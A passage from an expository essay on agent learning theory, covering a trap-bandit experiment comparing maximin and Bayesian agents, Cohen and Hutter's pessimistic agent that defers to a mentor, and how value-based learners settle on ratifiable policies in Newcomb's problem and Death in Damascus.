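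This is an improvement over ordinary learning theory, in which a precise hypothesis that is only roughly right may give no protection. But a designer still needs hypotheses that account for most of the good things that happen. A hypothesis that limited the average loss from bad luck would cover many cases, but the designer would have to choose the period to average over. With any fixed period, a world whose runs of bad luck keep getting longer would violate the hypothesis. If the period were the agent's whole life, the hypothesis would change with γ, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow.

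Kosoy agrees that low regret doesn't by itself keep the agent away from the stove. She thinks a natural learning algorithm would stay away, because it follows the best policy for some hypothesis that still fits its observations. It would touch the stove only if one of those hypotheses gave it a reason to. Her argument is plausible, but it relies on the algorithm's design, not on the low-regret guarantee.

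### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues showed both the benefit and the drawback of caution in an experiment. An agent chooses repeatedly between two arms, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, it only has to learn which arm pays more often. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is a trap that occasionally gives −1,000.

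All the agents have an ordinary prior over which arm pays better, but only the Bayesian agents also assign probabilities to the safe and risky worlds. Some Bayesians are greedy, always choosing the arm with the higher expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. Regret here is the loss compared with the best policy for someone who knows the world completely.

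| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maximin | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
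| 1% | Maximin | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. The expected value of pulling that arm is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, or 9.6 less than the other arm. The maximin agent's median regret in mostly risky worlds therefore corresponds to pulling the trapped arm once. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls it about 63 times in the median run.

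That Bayesian does learn from the evidence. A single catastrophe proves that the world is risky, because a safe world never gives −1,000, and she then avoids the trapped arm. But she gets almost no warning before the first catastrophe. Each pull of that arm has a 1% chance of causing one, so the first usually takes dozens of pulls to happen, and in more than a third of runs it never does.

Her prior was also extremely wrong, giving risky worlds a 1% chance when 99% of worlds were risky. If her prior chance of a risky world is r, then once she knows which arm pays better, she values that arm at 0.7 − 10r and the other at 0.3, so she avoids the better-paying arm whenever r is above 4%. A Bayesian who thought safe and risky worlds equally likely would have been about as cautious as the maximin agent. The experiment therefore supports the maximin rule over a confident and badly mistaken prior,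 but not over a prior that gives risky worlds even a moderate chance.

In mostly safe worlds, the maximin agent's median regret is 39.6, or about 99 pulls of the worse arm at 0.4 regret each. It learns which arm gives the higher reward, but uses this knowledge to avoid that arm. The medians leave out the Bayesian's rare disasters, so they somewhat exaggerate her advantage. In a risky world, an agent that ignores the danger has an average regret of about 610, and 1% of that adds about 6 to the Bayesian's average regret. She still does much better than the maximin agent.

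Over a longer game, a learning agent wouldn't have to accept this loss forever. It could treat "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses and test the arm that usually yields more. In a risky world, the first catastrophe would take 100 pulls on average, with an expected loss of 960. Spread over a million pulls, that is less than 0.001 per pull, while in a safe world the agent would gain 0.4 on nearly every pull. An agent that puts both worlds in a single unweighted set never has a reason to run this test.

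### Avoiding traps with a mentor

Testing makes sense only if the agent can survive a catastrophe. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter address the case where it can't in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their worst-case agent can hand control to a mentor, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe.

The agent begins as a Bayesian with a prior over models of the world. At each step, it collects the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen level, then judges each option by the model in which that option does worst. Raising the level adds models and makes the agent more pessimistic. Since a pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, it learns partly by letting a mentor act.

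Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while asking for help less and less often. This offers some protection against traps the agent couldn't safely discover for itself.

Cohen and Hutter assume realizability, meaning that the true world is among the agent's models. Kosoy and Appel drop that assumption but need hypotheses without traps to prove that an agent can learn. An agent in the real world would face both difficulties, since it can't describe the world exactly and can be destroyed by a mistake. The two approaches also use the worst case differently. Cohen and Hutter's agent considers the worst case over a set of models chosen by probability, so it ignores a disastrous model once evidence makes it improbable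 enough.

### Learning when a predictor is watching

Predictors create another difficulty, which affects ordinary learning algorithms more than maximin ones. Many ordinary algorithms are *value-based*, meaning they estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by James Bell, Linda Linsefors and colleagues, studies these algorithms. As Aryal and colleagues summarise the result, a value-based learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy and may never reach the best one.

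A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available action, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. Suppose the prizes are 10 and 1, and a predictor reads the agent's policy with an accuracy of 0.9. An agent that always one-boxes earns 9 on average, but would earn 10 on average from a single unexpected two-boxing. An agent that always two-boxes earns 2 on average, and would earn only 1 from a single unexpected one-boxing.

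If a learner begins by choosing each action half the time, the opaque box is full half the time, so one-boxing earns 5 on average and two-boxing earns 6. The learner therefore shifts towards two-boxing. By the time it one-boxes 10% of the time, the predictor fills the box in only 18% of rounds, and the averages have fallen to 1.8 and 2.8. Two-boxing still earns 1 more, so the learner keeps shifting towards it and ends up earning about 2 a round, although always one-boxing would have earned an average of 9.

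In other problems, a value-based learner may never settle on one choice. In Death in Damascus, a man who always goes to the city that has been safer so far makes that city dangerous, because Death knows his policy. He then switches, and the other city becomes dangerous. Over time he visits both cities about equally often, but Death knows each time where he is likely to go. He survives about as rarely as if he had stayed in one city, while a man who tossed a coin each day would survive half the time.

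Aryal and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by comparing whole policies, but it already knew how the predictor worked and had nothing to learn.

Appel and Kosoy's framework suggests how an agent could learn the same thing from experience. In their episodic problems, a single choice is a policy for a whole episode. An agent could similarly treat "one-box this round" and "two-box this round" as two arms of a slot machine. If the predictor examines the agent after it has picked an arm, one-boxing yields 9 on average and two-boxing yields 2, so the agent soon learns to one-box. But if the predictor reads only the probabilities with which the agent picks each arm, the agent faces the same problem as the value-based learner, and two-boxing again looks better by 1 in every round.
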